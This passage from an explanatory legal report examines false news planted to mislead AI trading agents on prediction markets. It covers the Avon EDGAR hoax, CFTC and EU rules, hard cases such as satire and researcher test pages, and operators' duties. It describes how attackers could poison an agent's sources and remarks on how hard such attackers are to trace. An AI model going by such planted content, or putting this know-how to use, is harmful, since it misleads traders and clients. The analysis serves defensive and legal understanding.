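The operator has to write these notices carefully. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition regarding manipulation and false information* (2021) bars people from making materially false statements to the CFTC that they knew or reasonably should have known were false. Another section makes it a felony to willfully lie to an exchange that is carrying out its official duties. If the operator has seen only a suspicious price chart, it is safer to write "The regulator told us it has made no decision" than "this trader planted the article."

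### How the SEC traced the false Avon offer

The 2015 Avon hoax shows what investigators can do with such records. The false takeover offer named a buyer called PTG Capital Partners and a price of $18.75 a share, 181% above the previous day's close. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Bulgarian Man Arrested And Charged In Manhattan Federal Court*, gave this timeline for May 14, based on the indictment:

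| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:34 a.m. | The offer appears on EDGAR, the SEC's filing system |
| Next half hour | Avon's shares rise from a low of $6.60 to a high of $8.00, and the New York Stock Exchange halts trading three times |
| About 11:59 a.m. | The accused trader sells part of his holding |
| About 12:04 p.m. | Bloomberg reports that Avon has called the offer fake |

Most traders seem to have doubted the offer. If a genuine offer would have raised the share price to $18.75, a price of $8.00 implies only about a 12% chance that it was real.

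The SEC (2015) traced the filing to an internet address in Sofia, Bulgaria. It also compared trading across several suspicious events and found brokerage accounts that had held the affected shares each time. Courthouse News reported that, according to the SEC's complaint, the same Sofia addresses had often accessed two of these accounts. The wording was another link, since prosecutors described the Avon offer as nearly identical in language to a false 2012 offer for Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory. Investigators of planted news can likewise compare its wording with that of earlier hoaxes.

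The SEC sued the trader, Nedko Nedev, and four companies on June 4, three weeks after the filing, and a court froze about $2 million in two accounts. The SEC's complaint alleged that he made $4,879 from the Avon filing and $23,368 from another false announcement, about the insurer Tower Group. Bulgarian police arrested him on US criminal charges in March 2016, according to the SEC's *Bulgarian Defendant in Avon Stock Manipulation Action Arrested in Criminal Case* (2016).

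The civil case ended in 2020. Two companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations and agreed to pay $1 million in penalties, plus about $31,270 in profits and interest, according to the SEC (2020). The court issued a default judgment ordering Nedev to pay $470,000, so no civil trial tested the evidence against him. The SEC dropped the other two companies from the case because they were fictitious.

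The penalties were about 52 times the alleged profits from Avon and Tower Group. At that ratio, an attacker would lose money on average if the chance of having to pay exceeded about 2%. An attacker who expects to remain anonymous may think the chance is lower.

The Rocky Mountain hoax, by contrast, failed because the offer appeared after the market closed and the company warned before trading opened that it looked fake. The shares rose only 4.6% during the next day's trading, and the accused trader sold nothing.

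A poisoner on a prediction market might be harder to trace. Filing on EDGAR required an application with a notary's stamp, which prosecutors say was forged, while posting a forum comment requires almost nothing. The trading account may be the better lead, unless the attacker never trades. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a new CFTC rule will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027.

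### US law on false news and event contracts

The SEC used securities law against the Avon scheme. Event contracts on US exchanges come under the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces. Three parts of the Act matter most for planted news:

| Provision | What it prohibits | Required state of mind | Must the price move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 6(c)(1) and CFTC Rule 180.1 | Deceptive schemes, untrue or misleading statements of important facts, and false market reports | Intent or recklessness | No |
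| Section 6(c)(3) and CFTC Rule 180.2 | Manipulating a price, or trying to | Specific intent to create an artificial price | Yes, except for an attempt |
| Section 9(a)(2), a criminal law | Manipulating a price, or knowingly sending false market reports | Knowledge, for false reports | No for false reports, if they tend to affect a price |

The CFTC's Rule 180.1 fits planted news best. The agency modeled it on the SEC's main fraud rule and uses court decisions about the SEC rule as a guide. A person can violate Rule 180.1 by acting recklessly, which means departing so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe they didn't know what they were doing. Honest mistakes and negligence don't violate the rule.

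For manipulation, the CFTC can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation or three times the gain, whichever is larger, under the amounts written in the U.S. Code. It can also order the violator to repay customers' losses. A criminal conviction under section 9(a)(2) carries up to ten years in prison.

CFTC staff confirmed in March 2026 that the bans on manipulation and deception apply to event contracts, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets* (2026), but a staff advisory isn't a court ruling. The CFTC also claims exclusive authority over contracts on sports, politics and culture, and Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports that it is seeking to write that view into its rules. If courts decided that some sports contracts are gambling products outside the Act, the bans might not apply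 to them.

The ban on false market reports covers reports about conditions that affect the price of a "commodity", which the Act defines to include far more than goods like wheat or oil. A false report about a drug's approval might qualify, but the CFTC could avoid that argument by relying on the part of Rule 180.1 that covers untrue statements in connection with a swap. The CFTC considers most event contracts to be swaps.

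Exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and they must have the capacity to prevent manipulation and price distortion (Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026)). A contract that settles on a page one employee can edit, like the Myrnohrad map, is an obvious concern. It is less clear whether an exchange must also consider how easily someone could fake news about the event. People can fake news about almost any event, so a strict reading would rule out nearly every contract. A more workable reading would require exchanges to monitor thin markets more closely where nobody can check the news quickly.

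On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule on contracts involving terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts. It takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). Akin Gump's *CFTC Proposes New Framework for Regulating Prediction Markets* explains that the June proposal would have had the agency weigh the risks of manipulation and unreliable settlement when judging such contracts. The final rule covers which contracts exchanges may list, but Rule 180.1 remains the main rule that applies to someone who plants false news. There appears to be no public CFTC case yet about news planted to deceive AI traders.

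### Whether EU law covers event contracts

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation (2014) bans spreading false or misleading information that is likely to give false signals about a financial instrument's price. It applies to people who knew or ought to have known that the information was false. That is easier to prove than the recklessness required by Rule 180.1, so a careless publisher is more likely to be liable under the EU regulation.

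The EU rule covers fewer markets, however. It applies to financial instruments that trade on EU venues, and to others whose value depends on those instruments. Under EU law, derivatives on inflation, official economic statistics and climatic variables can count as financial instruments, so a contract on inflation or the temperature in Paris could qualify if an EU venue listed it. A contract on football results is less likely to qualify, and national authorities may treat it as gambling. The regulation usually wouldn't cover a contract listed only in the United States.

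A false story can still break the EU rule through its effect on a different market. If the drug's maker has shares listed in Frankfurt, a false report of approval could mislead people who trade those shares, even if the author cared only about a prediction market in New York.

### Hard cases

**When only software reads the false report**, the element in doubt is deception. One part of Rule 180.1 refers to fraud "upon any person", and a defendant could argue that no person believed anything false. The CFTC would probably answer that the attacker deceived the operator through the operator's software. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the fraud convictions of a trader who misled other firms' automated systems with large orders he intended to cancel. The case supports the CFTC's side but doesn't settle the question, because it involved fake orders and a different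 fraud law. The CFTC also maintains that it need not prove anyone relied on the deception or lost money, and the rule covers attempts.

**Someone publishes a false story but never trades.** Intent and the story's connection to the market are the uncertain points. Section 6(c)(1) doesn't require the deceiver to buy or sell anything, so a supplier who plants false news to influence a company's decision market could violate it, assuming the Act covers that market. The case is much weaker against someone who invents a drug approval to attract visitors to a website, unaware that any contract exists. The CFTC reads the section's phrase "in connection with" broadly but accepts that it has limits.

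**An agent takes satire literally.** Both falsity and intent are in doubt. Suppose a comedy site reports that the regulator approved the drug after losing a bet. The claim is untrue, but the author doesn't expect anyone to believe it. An author who didn't think about software readers was at most negligent, and the CFTC has said that negligence isn't enough. The case changes if the author knows that agents read the site, buys contracts first and uses the comedy label as cover. Courts would then have to decide whether a statement that would fool a program but no sensible person can be misleading. Someone who copies the joke onto an ordinary news page without the label has a weaker defense.

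**An article is true but selective.** The element in doubt is whether the article counts as false. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibits leaving out an important fact if the omission makes a statement misleading. Suppose an article reports that the chair of an advisory panel praised the drug, but leaves out that the panel voted nine to two against it. The CFTC refused to exempt such half-truths, but whether one breaks the rule depends on the circumstances. Without a duty to disclose, simply staying silent isn't deceptive under the rule. Responsibility is harder to assign if the article includes the vote but a search service gives the agent only the sentence about the chair. A case against the author would be weak because the author did report the vote.

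**A researcher publishes a false test page.** Intent is again in doubt, because the researcher wants to measure how agents respond, not cheat traders, but knows that the claim is false and that an agent might act on it. Rule 180.1 has no written exception for research, and publishing a realistic claim about a live contract could be reckless even if no price moves. The rule's exception for good-faith mistakes wouldn't help, because it covers only mistaken reports to price reporting services. The researcher can avoid the problem by testing on a private archive.

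### What the operator owes clients and the market

An operator hasn't manipulated the market merely because its agent treated a false report as true and traded on it. That can change once the operator learns the report is false. If the agent also publishes its research, leaving the false claim online could then look reckless. Separating teams may not provide a defense, because some US courts have combined what different employees knew when deciding whether a company was at fault. Other courts have rejected this approach, and the CFTC declined to rule it out. A company would be in a weak position if its security team had marked an article as fake while another team kept sending it to customers.

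The operator's duties to its clients depend mostly on its role and its contracts. A company that manages clients' money usually owes them more than one that only sells software. An operator that falsely advertises that its agent verifies every report before trading could be liable for misrepresenting the risk, even if the original mistake would not have made it liable.

The operator should tell clients which trades depended on the false report, what happened to their money and whether any position remains open. To estimate the harm, the operator can compare the actual trade with the one the agent would have made without the report. In the example from the first section, the false article turned a $625 bet against approval into a $625 bet for it. If the regulator rejects the drug, the client loses $625 instead of gaining about $417, so the article cost the client about $1,042. If the regulator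 approves the drug, the client gains $938 instead of losing $625. The operator should disclose the incident in both cases, because the agent is still vulnerable even if the client happened to profit.

Rule 180.1 doesn't require an operator to warn the market that a report is false, and an operator that discovers this lawfully can generally trade on it. But the operator may owe its clients more than it owes other traders. If it trades for itself before closing their mistaken positions, it could profit at their expense, and the CFTC left open the possibility of treating such conduct as fraud. It is safer for the operator to tell the exchange first, then deal with the clients' positions, and only then consider trading for its own account.
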